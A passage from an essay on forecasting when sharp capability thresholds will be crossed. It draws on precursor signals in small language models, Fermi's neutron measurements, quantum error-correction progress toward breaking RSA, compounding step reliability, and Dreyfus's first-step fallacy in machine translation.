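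Early traces of copying in the model's output were no better at predicting when the skill would appear. They were present before the jump, but their timing was almost uncorrelated with it (−0.03). In these models, the useful warning signs were in the network's internal workings.

The precursor improved the forecasts, but by less than the correlation suggests, because the range to be predicted was already narrow. All 30 models learned the skill within the same span of 1,750 steps, so a forecaster who had seen similar runs could have guessed the midpoint every time and been off by at most 875 steps. Using the precursor, Howe predicted intervals 300 steps wide, and the skill appeared within them in all 15 runs kept aside for testing.

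Howe fixed the rule in advance, predicting arrival 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm. The prediction was right for all 10 wider models and for 9 of 10 models trained on a different artificial language. But it failed when Howe changed the training procedure. Halving the size of each training adjustment made the gap between alarm and arrival 2.27 times as long, and halving the number of examples per step had a similar effect.

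The proportion was more stable than the number of steps. Across 80 runs the alarm typically came 84% of the way to the skill's arrival, so

arrival step ≈ 1.19 × alarm step.

An alarm at step 5,000 would predict arrival near step 5,950, and one at step 12,000 would predict arrival near step 14,280. Howe noticed this pattern by looking back over the runs, and it is easy to find a pattern that is not there when working this way. Howe therefore fixed a range of 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step and tested it on five new runs with another training setting. Arrival fell inside the range in all five. Howe does not know why the alarm comes 84% of the way to arrival, and there is no strong reason to expect the same figure for other skills.

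### Runs in which the skill cannot form

A rule that always predicts success looks perfect if every run succeeds. To measure false alarms, researchers need cases in which the capability cannot arise, and they may have to build them.

Van Hofwegen and colleagues found such a case in bacteria. One of their strains lacked the citrate transporter gene and never produced a citrate user. Another lacked the gene for recovering succinate, and with citrate as the only food, it produced a citrate user after 134 days. Anyone who had stopped after two months would have put this slower strain in the same category as the first.

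Howe separates training runs in the same way. If a run would have succeeded with more training, an early alarm may have been correct. An alarm is clearly false only if the run could never have succeeded. The ten models trained on text without repetition could not succeed, because they had nothing to learn copying from. Howe added five single-layer models, in which the copying mechanism cannot form, and the precursor raised no alarm in those either.

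That result was better than Howe had expected. Howe had predicted that the precursor would form even without repetition and cause false alarms. The precursor did not form, because attending to the preceding token did not help with anything else in that language.

In Howe's second language it did help, because the choice of the next token depended on the one before. Two early versions failed, one because the models could not learn the language and the other because the language was so rich that copying did not form in the time available. In the final version, the precursor formed in the models that learned to copy, but it also produced false alarms in all ten blocked runs, so its likelihood ratio was about 1. It lost its value as evidence because something else was enough to explain it, which is also why feathers are weak evidence of flight.

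Requiring early traces of copying as well ended the false alarms. The copying signal alone also gave false alarms in 2 of 10 runs, so both signals had to appear at the same check. In the ten models that learned the skill, the combined rule exactly predicted the order in which they learned it, a median of 1,900 steps in advance.

Ten blocked runs are still a small sample. If a rule raises no alarm in ten, its false-alarm rate could be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Even if the rule always fires before a success, its likelihood ratio could then be as low as about 4. Howe had 33 blocked runs across the whole study, and the appropriate rule for each language raised no alarm in any of them. If it is fair to pool runs from different languages and designs, the upper limit on the false-alarm rate falls to about 9% and the lower limit on the likelihood ratio rises to about 11.

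Blocked runs also exposed failures of warning signals in a separate set of 466 grokking runs. On one arithmetic task, the blocked networks, which could not succeed, showed stronger signs of progress than the successful ones showed before their jump. No rule Howe tried gave useful warning on that task while keeping false alarms to 5%. Another internal signal had seemed to give 34,200 steps of notice, but it raised false alarms on new blocked runs. It had mostly been detecting the changes Howe made to the training.

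### What this would take in a large model

Howe, the sole author, ran the experiments on one graphics card and recorded the predictions in a public repository instead of with an independent registry. The models Howe trained are tiny, and the languages are artificial. Howe also examined public models, in which the precursor came before the skill, but their developers had released only one run for each setting. Such runs can confirm this order, but they can't test whether the precursor predicts differences between otherwise identical runs.

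A deeper limit is that Howe knew where to look, because earlier researchers had already worked out which mechanism precedes copying. Nobody has done this for most dangerous capabilities. Access to the inside of a system is not enough. Blount and colleagues sequenced 29 complete genomes and found a plausible preparatory mutation in a gene that regulates metabolism, but could not move it between strains to test it. An AI developer can likewise read every number in a model without knowing which ones matter for a skill that has not appeared.

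Large developers also train one expensive model at a time, so they have no set of 30 sibling models to compare. They could build blocked runs, in which the capability cannot arise, at a smaller scale by removing whatever the capability needs from the training data, as Howe recommends. This is harder for a broad skill than for copying. Moonshot removed security data from its additional training, and the resulting model still solved 81% of the hacking tasks, so a run like that would not work as a blocked run.

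Replays avoid some of these problems because they can be run without knowing the mechanism. A developer could take saved copies from several points in a model's history, all of which score zero on the target, and give each the same short course of training on it. If the later copies learned faster, the earlier training had prepared them. The course would have to be short, because the Idaho experiments show that unprepared bacteria also succeed when selection is strong, which removes the difference the test was meant to find.

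## Sharp thresholds that are approached by measurable steps

Researchers need replays when nobody knows which changes bring a capability closer. In some cases, however, theory identifies the variable that matters, and researchers can measure it directly, even if the capability does not appear until that variable reaches a certain value.

Some capabilities have no weak version. A partial eye is useful to its owner, but a password with 19 of its 20 characters right opens nothing, and a chain reaction that can almost sustain itself still dies out. These cases best support the view that a capability is either present or absent, but it may still be possible to measure how close the full capability is.

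### Neutron counts before the first reactor

When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, which can split further atoms. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, Smyth's official account of the American bomb project, defines the reproduction factor k as the number of new neutrons that fission produces for each free neutron present at the start. If 100 neutrons lead to 105 new ones, k is 1.05 and the reaction grows, but if they lead to 99, k is 0.99 and it dies out.

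Below 1, each generation of neutrons is smaller than the one before. A single neutron leads on average to k neutrons in the next generation, k² in the one after, and so on, which gives a total of

1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k).

The total is 10 neutrons when k is 0.9, 100 when it is 0.99 and 1,000 when it is 0.999. Below k = 1, the material multiplies the neutrons it receives more strongly as k rises, but the reaction stops soon after the supply does. At k = 1 the total has no limit. A reaction is therefore either self-sustaining or not, even though multiplication increases continuously as k approaches 1.

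A pile of uranium and graphite also loses neutrons through its surface, so a small pile cannot sustain a reaction however good its materials are. Enrico Fermi's group used small piles anyway. They put a neutron source near the bottom and measured how quickly the neutron count fell with distance from it. From this they calculated the k that the same mixture would have in an infinitely large pile, where no neutrons escape. Smyth gives these results:

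| When | Uranium in the test pile | k for an infinite pile |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 1941 | Commercial oxide, 2% to 5% impurities | 0.87 |
| May 1942 | Purer oxide, under 1% impurities | 0.98 |
| July 1942 | Highly purified oxide | 1.007 |
| Later in 1942 | Purified oxide, two grades of graphite | 1.03 and 1.04 |
| Later in 1942 | Purified metal | 1.07 |

According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982), the physicists built 30 such piles before the final one. None sustained a reaction, but all were too small to do so whether or not the project would succeed. The 30 failures therefore had a likelihood ratio of 1, while the values of k from the same piles were strong evidence.

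In autumn 1941 everyone agreed that purer materials would raise k, but nobody could be certain that it would pass 1 rather than level off at, say, 0.99. The physicists had better grounds for optimism than the trend alone, because they knew that impurities and nitrogen in the air were absorbing some of the neutrons, and that both could be removed. Before the July measurement, the project's leader in Chicago, Arthur Compton, predicted that purified oxide and graphite would reach 1.04 or 1.05 with the air pumped out.

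The July value of 1.007 showed that a reactor was possible, but it would have had to be very large. The figures in *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (Fermi, 1952) imply that the radius a pile needs is inversely proportional to the square root of k − 1. The pile that eventually worked had an average k of about 1.054 and an effective radius of 3.55 metres. At 1.007 the radius would have been almost 10 metres and the volume about 20 times as large, at a time when pure uranium was scarce. Each further gain in purity raised k and so reduced the size of the reactor needed.

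### Predicting the critical layer

In November 1942 the group began to build the full pile in layers, in a squash court at the University of Chicago. Every night they left a piece of indium foil near the centre, and in the morning they measured how radioactive the neutrons had made it. The group needed to allow for the pile's growing size, since a larger pile has more neutrons at its centre even if k does not improve. If the mixture had a k of exactly 1 in an infinite pile, the foil's activity A would rise in proportion to the square of the pile's effective radius R, and R²/A would stay constant. With a better mixture, R²/A falls as the pile grows and reaches zero at the layer where the reaction becomes self-sustaining. Fermi recorded these values, among others:

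| Layers built | Foil activity A (counts per minute) | R²/A |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 |
| 29 | 221 | 229 |
| 36 | 470 | 149 |
| 45 | 1,360 | 70 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 |
| 57 | No limit | – |

A straight line through the values at layers 15 and 29 reaches zero at about layer 49. A line through layers 36 and 45 reaches zero at layer 53, and one through layers 51 and 54 reaches it at layer 56, where Fermi put the critical point. The early forecasts are too low because the curve flattens as it falls, but even the first is only about seven layers too low. The design calculations were too high. Smyth reports that the pile became critical at three quarters of the height that the most cautious estimate required.

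On 2 December a physicist pulled the last control rod out in stages. After each stage the neutron count rose and then levelled off, as it should when k is below 1, and Fermi predicted where it would settle. After the final stage the count kept climbing. The army had begun negotiating before this demonstration with the chemical company du Pont to build reactors on the same principle, at a plant that would cost $350 million.

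Crossing the threshold also caused no sudden surge. With every absorber removed, the effective k of the finished pile was 1.0006, and the neutron count doubled roughly once a minute. The growth was slow because about 1% of the neutrons from fission emerge late. The group stopped the first run at half a watt. People who prepare for a dangerous capability need to know both how sharp its threshold is and how fast things will change after it, because one does not determine the other.

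### Why the largest number factored is a poor gauge

Quantum computers have a similar threshold. They store information in qubits, which can hold combinations of 0 and 1. In principle, a large one could use Shor's algorithm to factor very large numbers and so break RSA, a widely used form of encryption. Many people judge progress by the largest number a quantum computer has factored, which is the wrong variable. Researchers factored 15 in 2001, and *Why haven't quantum computers factored 21 yet?* (Gidney, 2025) explains why nobody had properly factored 21 by August 2025.

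Most of the work in Shor's algorithm is a series of multiplications in which the machine keeps only the remainder after dividing by the number it is factoring. For 15, six of the eight multiplications are by 1, so the machine can skip them. Another takes very few operations, and the last only swaps some bits. For 21, none of the ten is by 1, and most take many operations. Gidney's circuit for 21 has 2,405 operations that link two qubits, more than 100 times as many as the circuit for 15. So many operations probably require error correction, which could multiply the number of qubits by 100. Factoring 21, the second step on this scale, may therefore be 10,000 times as hard as factoring 15, so the record could remain unchanged for 24 years while the machines improved greatly.

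The factoring record can also rise without any progress. Some experiments that claim to have factored 21 simplified the circuit in ways that amount to already knowing the answer. The computer scientist Aaronson notes in *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools* that people have factored six- and seven-digit numbers with a different kind of quantum device, using a method that neither beats ordinary computers nor scales up.

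In April 2026 a commenter on Aaronson's blog used quantum computers' slow progress from factoring 15 toward factoring 21 to estimate that they would factor 100 in about the year 2426. Aaronson replied that asking when a quantum computer will factor 35 is like asking the Manhattan Project in 1943 for "at least a small nuclear explosion". It would have been more informative to ask how much uranium-235 and plutonium the project had, how much it needed for a critical mass, and how much its plants would produce each month. The equivalent questions for quantum computing are how often two-qubit operations fail, how low the failure rate must be for error correction to work, and how many extra qubits the correction requires.

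The commenter objected that an argument about what happens once the technology works means little if it never works. The objection is reasonable, because the comparison depends on the theory behind it. A reactor had already run by 1943, but nobody has built a large quantum computer. Aaronson answered that programmable machines with hundreds of qubits already behave as the theory predicts, and asked which later step the commenter expected to fail. If the commenter named a specific step, both of them could check it.

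### Error rates and logical qubits in late 2026

Error correction stores one reliable *logical qubit* across many physical qubits, so that a few failures do not destroy the information. The extra qubits bring extra failures of their own. Correction therefore helps only if the physical error rate p is below a threshold p_th. Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, give the rule for the logical error rate:

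p_L ∝ (p/p_th)^((d+1)/2)

Here d is the code distance, which measures how much redundancy the code has and takes odd values. Each step up, from 3 to 5 or from 5 to 7, multiplies the logical error rate by p/p_th. Each step therefore halves the logical error rate if physical errors occur at half the threshold rate, but doubles it if they occur at twice the threshold rate, in which case a bigger machine makes more logical errors. The ratio p/p_th has the same role here as k had in Chicago.

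Google's Willow chip had already passed this threshold, as Aaronson, in *The Google Willow thing*, describes, with a logical qubit that lasted longer as the code grew. In October 2026 Lavasani and colleagues, at the company Quantinuum, reported a much steeper improvement. They stored a logical qubit through 20 cycles of error correction, thousands of times over:

| Code distance | Physical qubits | Runs that failed | Logical errors per cycle |
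|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13 | 178 of 15,840 | 5.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 5 | 37 | 17 of 21,600 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 7 | 73 | 3 of 29,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |

Errors fell about 12-fold with each step. The last row is uncertain because it is based on three failures. Storing information is also easier than computing with it. When the team ran operations on pairs of logical qubits at distance 5, about 7 in 100,000 failed.

In November, IBM and the University of Chicago reported a computation on 70 logical qubits. Rojas (2026), in *A chilled processor finished a calculation in 15 minutes*, writes that encoding cut error rates to about a tenth of the physical rates, and that ordinary computers could not practically reproduce the result. The computation included 468 T gates, a kind of operation that general quantum computing requires and that error correction makes resource-intensive.

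For comparison, *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues* (2026) estimates that breaking RSA-2048, the version of RSA with 2,048-bit numbers, would take 2,358 logical qubits and just under a billion Toffoli gates, each of which takes several T gates. The IBM machine fell short by a factor of about 34 in logical qubits and more than two million in T gates. Counting logical qubits alone would make the machine look much closer to breaking RSA-2048 than it was.

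The scaling rule gives a rough estimate of what remains. If 2,358 logical qubits each go through one cycle of error correction for every Toffoli gate, there are about 2.3 trillion chances of a logical error. To expect fewer than one error, the rate per cycle must be below about 4 × 10⁻¹³. Starting from Quantinuum's 5 × 10⁻⁶, seven more 12-fold reductions would be enough. That means distance 21, which takes 661 physical qubits for each logical qubit in the same layout, or about 1.6 million in total. Real designs need several cycles per gate and extra qubits to prepare special states, though they can also use more compact codes. The biggest assumption is that the 12-fold reduction continues in codes far larger than any Quantinuum has run. Its present machine cannot hold two of the distance-7 blocks at once.

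The number of qubits required has also been falling. A 2019 design needed about 20 million physical qubits to break RSA-2048 in eight hours. With a similar hardware model, *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues* needs one million qubits running for 2.66 days, or 3.18 million running for 16 hours. Other designs need far fewer qubits but assume hardware with special properties. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) estimates about 23,000 qubits and 3.14 days, assuming that one of the two main kinds of error never occurs. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) estimates 67,000 to 102,000 qubits for two versions of the RSA-2048 attack. Its authors own shares in a company developing such machines.

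A forecaster therefore has to follow both quantum computers and the estimates of what they must achieve. Someone who watched only the factoring record would have missed both changes. In late 2026, the machines have error rates below the error threshold but are far too small to break RSA-2048. Aaronson said in April that he could not rule out that a machine would break real encryption within three or four years.

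### Twenty steps that must all succeed

A quantum computation is an extreme case of a common kind of task, in which every step in a long series must succeed. If a task has 20 independent steps and each succeeds with probability r, the probability of completing the task is r²⁰. The last column below gives the probability of at least one success in 20 attempts at the whole task.

| Reliability of each step | Whole task succeeds | At least one success in 20 attempts |
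|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.08% | 2% |
| 80% | 1.2% | 21% |
| 90% | 12% | 92% |
| 95% | 36% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 82% | over 99.9% |

The formula is continuous, but its results look like a threshold. Raising the reliability of each step from 70% to 80% removes a third of the errors, but the whole task still almost always fails. The whole task goes from rarely succeeding to usually succeeding when per-step reliability rises from 90% to 99%. Seeing no successes in 20 attempts at the whole task tells a tester little about whether the steps are 70% or 80% reliable, since the probability of that result is 98% in the first case and 79% in the second. A few hundred trials of the separate steps would distinguish the two cases.

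Researchers can also use the formula to forecast success on the whole task from the trend in per-step reliability. If a model's steps are 80% reliable and each new generation halves the error rate, the next four generations complete the task 12%, 36%, 60% and 78% of the time. Nobody could have predicted this rise from the first model's score of about 1% alone. For long tasks, halving the error rate per step also roughly doubles the number of steps that a model can complete half the time. A steady fall in errors can therefore produce exponential growth in the length of task a model can handle.

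All of this assumes that every step is possible. A *bottleneck* is a missing component that holds the whole at zero however good the other components are. If 19 steps are 99% reliable and the model can never do the twentieth, the average reliability is 94%, but the probability of success is

0.99¹⁹ × 0 = 0.

Suppose a task has 20 independent steps, and a system completes 19 of them 99% of the time but always fails the twentieth. The whole task then fails every time, however much the other 19 steps improve. If the system starts completing the twentieth step half the time, it completes the whole task 41% of the time, and if that step reaches 99%, the figure rises to 82%. An average score across the steps doesn't show this, so testers should also report the score for the weakest step. They should also be cautious about calling the full capability distant, because improving a single step could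 be enough.

A missing component is a bottleneck only if nothing can replace it. Pure uranium metal was almost impossible to get for most of 1942, and Smyth writes that this seriously delayed the work. By November the project had only about six tons. The group put the metal near the centre of the pile and used oxide for most of the rest, which was worse but good enough. Someone who considered metal essential and tracked only its supply would have expected the reactor later than it came.

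### When the steps are not independent

Multiplying the reliabilities of separate steps gives the wrong answer if success at one step changes the chance of success at another. If a model misunderstands one 20-step task in ten and gets every step of it wrong, but makes no mistakes on the others, each step succeeds 90% of the time and so does the whole task. Multiplying would predict 12%. Multiplying can also overestimate success, because steps may look more reliable in separate tests than they are in sequence. A model may make an early choice that passes as correct but makes later steps harder, or it may lose track of details as the work goes on. The safe method is to measure how often each step succeeds after all the earlier ones have succeeded, because multiplying those figures is correct whether or not the steps are independent.

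If a model notices every failed step and retries it once with the same 90% chance of success, each step becomes 99% reliable and the success rate on the whole task rises from 12% to 82%. A tester who forbids retries could therefore badly underestimate what the model can do in practice. The gain disappears if both attempts fail for the same reason, or if the model does not notice the failure.

Shared causes of failure make a chain more likely to succeed than its separate steps suggest, but they make backups less useful. Quantum error correction depends on backups, so the Quantinuum team checked for shared causes. The team's qubits can leak into states outside the two that the computer uses and stay there, and a single leaked qubit can set off a cascade of faults in its neighbours. Pumping leaked qubits back into use cut logical errors 4-fold at distance 3 and 8-fold at distance 5. With this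 pumping, error signals in the distance-7 runs were correlated only within a cycle and between adjacent cycles. The team found no significant sign of longer-lasting faults, which would have made the 12-fold reductions a poor basis for forecasting larger codes.

### Jumps that depend on the scoring

The same arithmetic is central to a dispute about language models. Jason Wei and colleagues argued in 2022 that large models have *emergent abilities*, meaning that models perform no better than chance at some tasks until they reach a certain size or amount of computing power, and then suddenly do much better. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives multi-step reasoning and specialised coding as examples. If abilities arrive this way, tests on smaller models give no warning of them.

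Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jump may come from the scoring. Researchers had often used measures such as exact match, which gives no credit for an answer that is nearly right. Suppose a correct answer is 20 tokens long. If the chance of getting each token right rises steadily with model size, from 80% to 90% to 99%, the share of perfect answers goes from 1% to 12% to 82%, as in the table above. The share of correct tokens would rise gradually. *Agentic Large Language Models* summarises the finding that measures such as the probability a model assigns to the right token improve smoothly and predictably with scale, even where exact match jumps.

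People often care about exactly the measure that jumps, which is an obvious answer to Schaeffer. A program that is 95% correct may not run, and an attacker who completes 19 of the 20 steps of a break-in has not got in. The sudden gain in usefulness here is real, even though the model improved gradually. Similarly, Nilsson's animals gained visual tasks one at a time while their eyes changed gradually.

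The two sides are partly answering different questions, since exact match can be the right way to measure what a model can do today even if it poorly measures how close the model is to doing more. Schaeffer's argument helps forecasters less than it may seem to, because they have to choose a measure before the ability appears and know what value it must reach. Someone looking back can try many measures until one turns out to be smooth. The argument also doesn't show that every jump comes from the scoring. In Howe's small models, early traces of copying in the output hardly predicted when the skill would appear, but an internal precursor did.

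### Forecasting from finer measures

The usual smooth measure is *loss*, which is lower when a model gives higher probability to the text that actually comes next. Loss is easy to extrapolate, but it reveals little about how well a model does particular tasks. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) looked for a measure that is both smooth and specific to the task. On hard problems, small or half-trained models may all score close to zero, which leaves no trend to extrapolate. But a model that cannot solve a problem may still assign high probability to the right steps in someone else's solution.

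The researchers therefore gave models worked solutions and recorded how well each model predicted each successive token. They created 80 candidate measures by combining ten statistics, such as whether the correct token was among the model's top five predictions, with eight ways of weighting the tokens, some of which emphasised rare tokens or those where the model's prediction was uncertain. Using 18 models and six difficult benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming, they chose a combination of measures based on four of the benchmarks, then used it to rank the models on the other two.

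On benchmarks it had not been fitted to, the best combination had an average rank correlation of 0.81 with the models' real scores, compared with 0.54 for the best single measure and 0.36 for loss on general text. The researchers also predicted models' later accuracy from early training checkpoints, over an 18-fold increase in computing power, with about half the error of the alternatives. This is good evidence that a score near zero can hide differences that other measurements detect. It also supports using measures tied to the task over general ones, since models with nearly identical loss can differ greatly in what they can do.

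The method has limits for a capability that no model has yet. It needs worked solutions, which people can write only if they can already do the task. In the ranking tests, stronger AI models wrote the solutions. Recognising a good step is also easier than producing one, and a model that makes an early mistake must continue from its own work rather than an expert's. A model could therefore predict an expert's steps well and still fail the task.

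A ranking shows which model is closer to success, but not how close. Fermi knew from theory that the critical value of k was 1, but nobody has a theory that gives the score at which a language model will begin to succeed at a new task. Researchers can estimate that score from models that have already succeeded, but no such models exist for a capability that has not yet been achieved. The best substitute may be to find the scores at which earlier models began to pass easier tasks of the same kind, and use them to predict the score for the next task before any model passes it.

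## When early success does not lead further

A model's scores on easier tasks can rise for years and then level off before the model can do a harder one. The opposite error to threshold dismissal is to treat every early success as a step toward the harder task. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who criticised AI research for nearly five decades, called this the *first-step fallacy*. He credited the idea to Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician who worked on machine translation in the 1950s.

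*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes Dreyfus's definition of the fallacy, which is to assume that all work since the first AI programs lies on a single continuous path to AI. On that assumption, even a trivial improvement is a step forward. In 2012 Dreyfus compared the fallacy to climbing a hill and expecting to eventually reach the sky. Mitchell found the same assumption in announcements that called the chess computer Deep Blue the first step of an AI revolution and the language model GPT-3 a step toward general intelligence.

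Bar-Hillel thought AI researchers underestimated how much work remained, because getting a computer to do something badly is much easier than getting it to do the same thing well. On this view, an early result is still a real step toward the goal. Dreyfus thought Bar-Hillel too generous. He held that nobody should call a result even an easy first step without reason to believe that more such steps would reach the goal.

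### What a first step is evidence of

Dreyfus's argument has four steps:

1. A method succeeds on the easy part of a problem.
2. The hard part may contain an obstacle that the method cannot get past.
3. The early success therefore does not guarantee that the method will solve the problem.
4. There is therefore no reason to think that the early success was progress.

The third step follows from the first two, but the fourth does not follow from the third. An early success can make eventual success more likely without guaranteeing it. Suppose 90% of methods that eventually solve a problem do well on its easy part, as do 70% of methods that never solve it. The likelihood ratio is about 1.3, and an early success raises a 20% chance of eventual success to 24%. Researchers tend to begin with easy problems, so both percentages should usually be high and early success should usually be weak evidence.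 To conclude that early success is no evidence at all, Dreyfus needed another premise, such as that an impassable obstacle lies ahead.

The image of the hill makes this premise easy to overlook, because everyone knows that hills don't reach the sky. A walker in thick fog who doesn't know whether they are on a hill or a mountain does learn something from an hour of steady climbing.

Dreyfus (1965) had used a similar image in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*. Two AI researchers had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal", and Dreyfus replied that by this definition the first man to climb a tree had made progress toward the moon. Although the climber is a few metres closer, distance from the moon is the wrong measure, just as the largest number factored is the wrong measure of a quantum computer.

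### Papert's reply

In the 1965 report, Dreyfus found that programs for playing games, solving problems and translating languages had all succeeded early and then run into unexpected difficulties. He argued that the obstacle was that digital computers have to work through possibilities explicitly, whereas people notice what matters in a situation without checking every possibility. He concluded that digital computers could not translate natural languages and could play chess and go only to a small extent, and that significant progress on such tasks would need an entirely different sort of computer.

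The mathematician and AI researcher Seymour Papert thought Dreyfus's argument went far beyond the evidence. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968) objected that Dreyfus took the failure of one algorithm as a reason to believe that no algorithm could work. He also objected that Dreyfus treated whether computers could play chess as a yes-or-no question, when some could play it to some degree. Finally, he criticized Dreyfus for drawing conclusions about all digital computers from the small machines of the time, without asking what one with a million times the capacity could do.

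Chess and checkers show why capacity matters. Papert took 30 as a plausible average number of legal moves in a chess position, and 7 in checkers. A program that examines every sequence of *n* moves, counting both players' moves, must therefore examine about

30ⁿ sequences in chess, or 7ⁿ in checkers.

Looking six moves ahead means searching 729 million sequences in chess and about 118,000 in checkers. A computer a million times as powerful could look about four moves further ahead in chess and seven in checkers. The games differ in degree, as Papert said, but Dreyfus was right that searching every sequence soon takes a great deal of computation.

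Papert also asked how Dreyfus had measured the stagnation he described. Aviation pioneers built whole aeroplanes, while later engineers worked on specialised problems, so an outsider who counted only finished machines might have thought aviation had stalled. The point is fair, but it could excuse any lack of results unless researchers say in advance which problems they expect to solve. Papert had better evidence in chess. Dreyfus had written in 1965 that no program could play even amateur chess, and Papert then arranged for him to play Richard Greenblatt's MIT program, which beat him soundly. One game against one amateur was little evidence that a computer would ever beat the world champion, but it showed that chess programs had improved.

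### Why Bar-Hillel thought good translation was impossible

Bar-Hillel (1960) wrote in *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* that in June 1952 he was probably the only person in the world who spent more than half his time on machine translation. He estimated that by the end of 1958 the field had the equivalent of 200 to 250 full-time workers and had spent about three million dollars that year.

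The simplest machine translation systems looked up each word in a mechanical dictionary and printed an equivalent. An English-speaking scientist could usually get the gist of a Russian paper from the result, with some effort. Many researchers concluded that a working system was close. Bar-Hillel thought researchers had solved many problems, but only the simplest ones.

His main argument, which Bar-Hillel (1960), in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, set out separately, concerns a boy looking for his toy box. The boy finds it, and the story continues: "The box was in the pen." A reader knows at once that this is a playpen, because a toy box does not fit inside a writing pen. The argument has three premises:

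1. A good translator must choose the right meaning in sentences like this.
2. The choice depends on knowledge of the world, such as the usual sizes of things.
3. No computer can have this knowledge.

Bar-Hillel argued that looking at nearby words was not enough to determine a word's meaning. A program that uses the word "inkstand" as a clue that "pen" means a writing pen will get "The pen was in the inkstand" right and "The inkstand was in the pen" wrong. He called the idea of giving the machine an encyclopedia "utterly chimerical", because people know an unlimited number of facts. Someone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. He accepted that a computer might make such inferences, but he knew of no serious proposal for getting it to make them when a person would.

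This evidence supports a claim only about the methods of 1960, but Bar-Hillel said he had almost fully demonstrated that high-quality automatic translation was unattainable "not only in the near future but altogether".

Bar-Hillel also explained why the early results looked better than they were. Suppose a 20-word Russian sentence has 30,000 possible English renderings, and a program settles all but four words, each of which still has three possible meanings. Only 3⁴ = 81 renderings remain, so the program seems to have done 99.7% of the work. But picking one rendering out of 30,000 takes about 15 yes-or-no choices, and picking one out of 81 takes about 6. By this measure more than 40% of the work remains, and it consists of the choices the program could not make. Bar-Hillel thought that leaving only four words ambiguous was itself optimistic for the methods of the time.

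### How translation succeeded by another method

Machine translation became good when researchers stopped relying on hand-written dictionaries and rules and instead trained systems on large collections of text. Mitchell lists it among the advances due to deep neural networks, which have many layers. Bar-Hillel's first two premises have held up well, but the third was wrong. Nobody had to write the universal encyclopedia, because networks trained on enough text acquired much of the necessary knowledge from it.

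Bar-Hillel came close to foreseeing how machines would learn to translate. Bar-Hillel (1959) listed machines that learn to translate among basic problems worth investigating. A year later he wrote that machines unable to learn would never consistently produce good translations. But he thought his colleagues overrated statistics, and later systems learned to translate largely from statistical patterns in text.

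By 2026, machine translations often compared well with human ones. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) reports how an AI judge ranked many translation systems and two kinds of human entry. Translations that people wrote from scratch had an average rank of 13.3, in the middle of the table and behind several AI systems. Machine translations that people had corrected came first, with an average rank of 1.3. Bar-Hillel had recommended this combination of machine and editor in 1960. The ranking may only reflect the judge's bias toward translations that stay close to the structure of the original, but *REBEAL* (2026) also concludes that human reference translations are no longer the best.

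Translation systems can still make mistakes on sentences like Bar-Hillel's. For *Last Translation Benchmark*, Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026) asked leading systems to translate "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record" into Czech. Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all used a feminine word for the nurses, although holders of a men's record are men. The benchmark has 3,456 difficult examples in 109 languages. Contributors looked for examples that leading systems get wrong, so the benchmark shows which problems remain but not how common they are.

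### Was the early work progress?

What counts as progress toward a capability depends on whether we are judging a method or a field. A method makes progress if further work on it brings the capability closer, while a field makes progress if its work brings the capability closer by any route.

Word-by-word translation improved, but the improvements did not bring high-quality translation closer. According to Dreyfus, after ten years of research and about 16 million dollars from five US government agencies, researchers had mainly learned how complicated grammar and meaning are. This was still progress, and Bar-Hillel's sentence about the pen is a good example of it. The sentence revealed a missing component, though it also made success look further away.

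Most of what later made good translation possible came from outside the field, including faster chips, huge collections of digital text and better ways of training neural networks. A forecaster who watched only translation programs would have missed nearly all of it.

Dreyfus's comparison with alchemy fits this history well. The alchemists' methods could never have turned lead into gold. Later scientists could do it, but only after they gave up alchemy and studied the atomic nucleus.

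The early chess programs, by contrast, were first steps toward a machine champion, although their results in 1965 looked about as disappointing as those of the translation programs. When Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, it relied mainly on searching enormous numbers of positions, as the early programs had done on a much smaller scale.

### Methods that improve toward a limit

A method can improve every year and still never reach its target. Researchers usually make small changes to it, such as adding a dictionary entry or a grammar rule. They may then get stuck at a local optimum, as the simulated animals did with their pinhole eyes. A better method may perform worse at first, as the first lenses did, which discourages people from switching.

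Shrinking gains can give an early indication of such a limit. If the latest gain is *g* and each further gain is a fraction *r* of the one before, then

total future gain = g × r / (1 − r).

Suppose a translation method scores 40, 60, 70 and 75 out of 100 in successive years. Each gain is half the previous one, so *r* is 0.5, the future gains add up to 5, and the score will approach 80, never reaching a target of 90. But the estimate is sensitive to *r*. If later gains shrank by only a fifth each year, the score would approach 95. Four scores are too few to distinguish these cases reliably, and a single new idea could change the pattern.

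Better hardware can hide a method's limit. Mitchell quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who thought that AI researchers had long pursued a dead-end approach because ever-faster chips kept improving their results. This can happen, but faster chips can also help a method reach its target, as they did in chess. The important question is whether more computing power raises the method's limit. It did for chess search, but a program that translated word by word from a dictionary would have produced the same poor translation on a faster computer, only sooner.

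### Signs of a route and signs of a dead end

One sign that a method is a route to the target is that known obstacles are shrinking. In early machine translation research, dictionaries grew, but the main obstacle, choosing the right word from its context, did not shrink. Anthony Oettinger, who built the first mechanical dictionary in 1954, wrote about nine years later that this problem was still unsolved.

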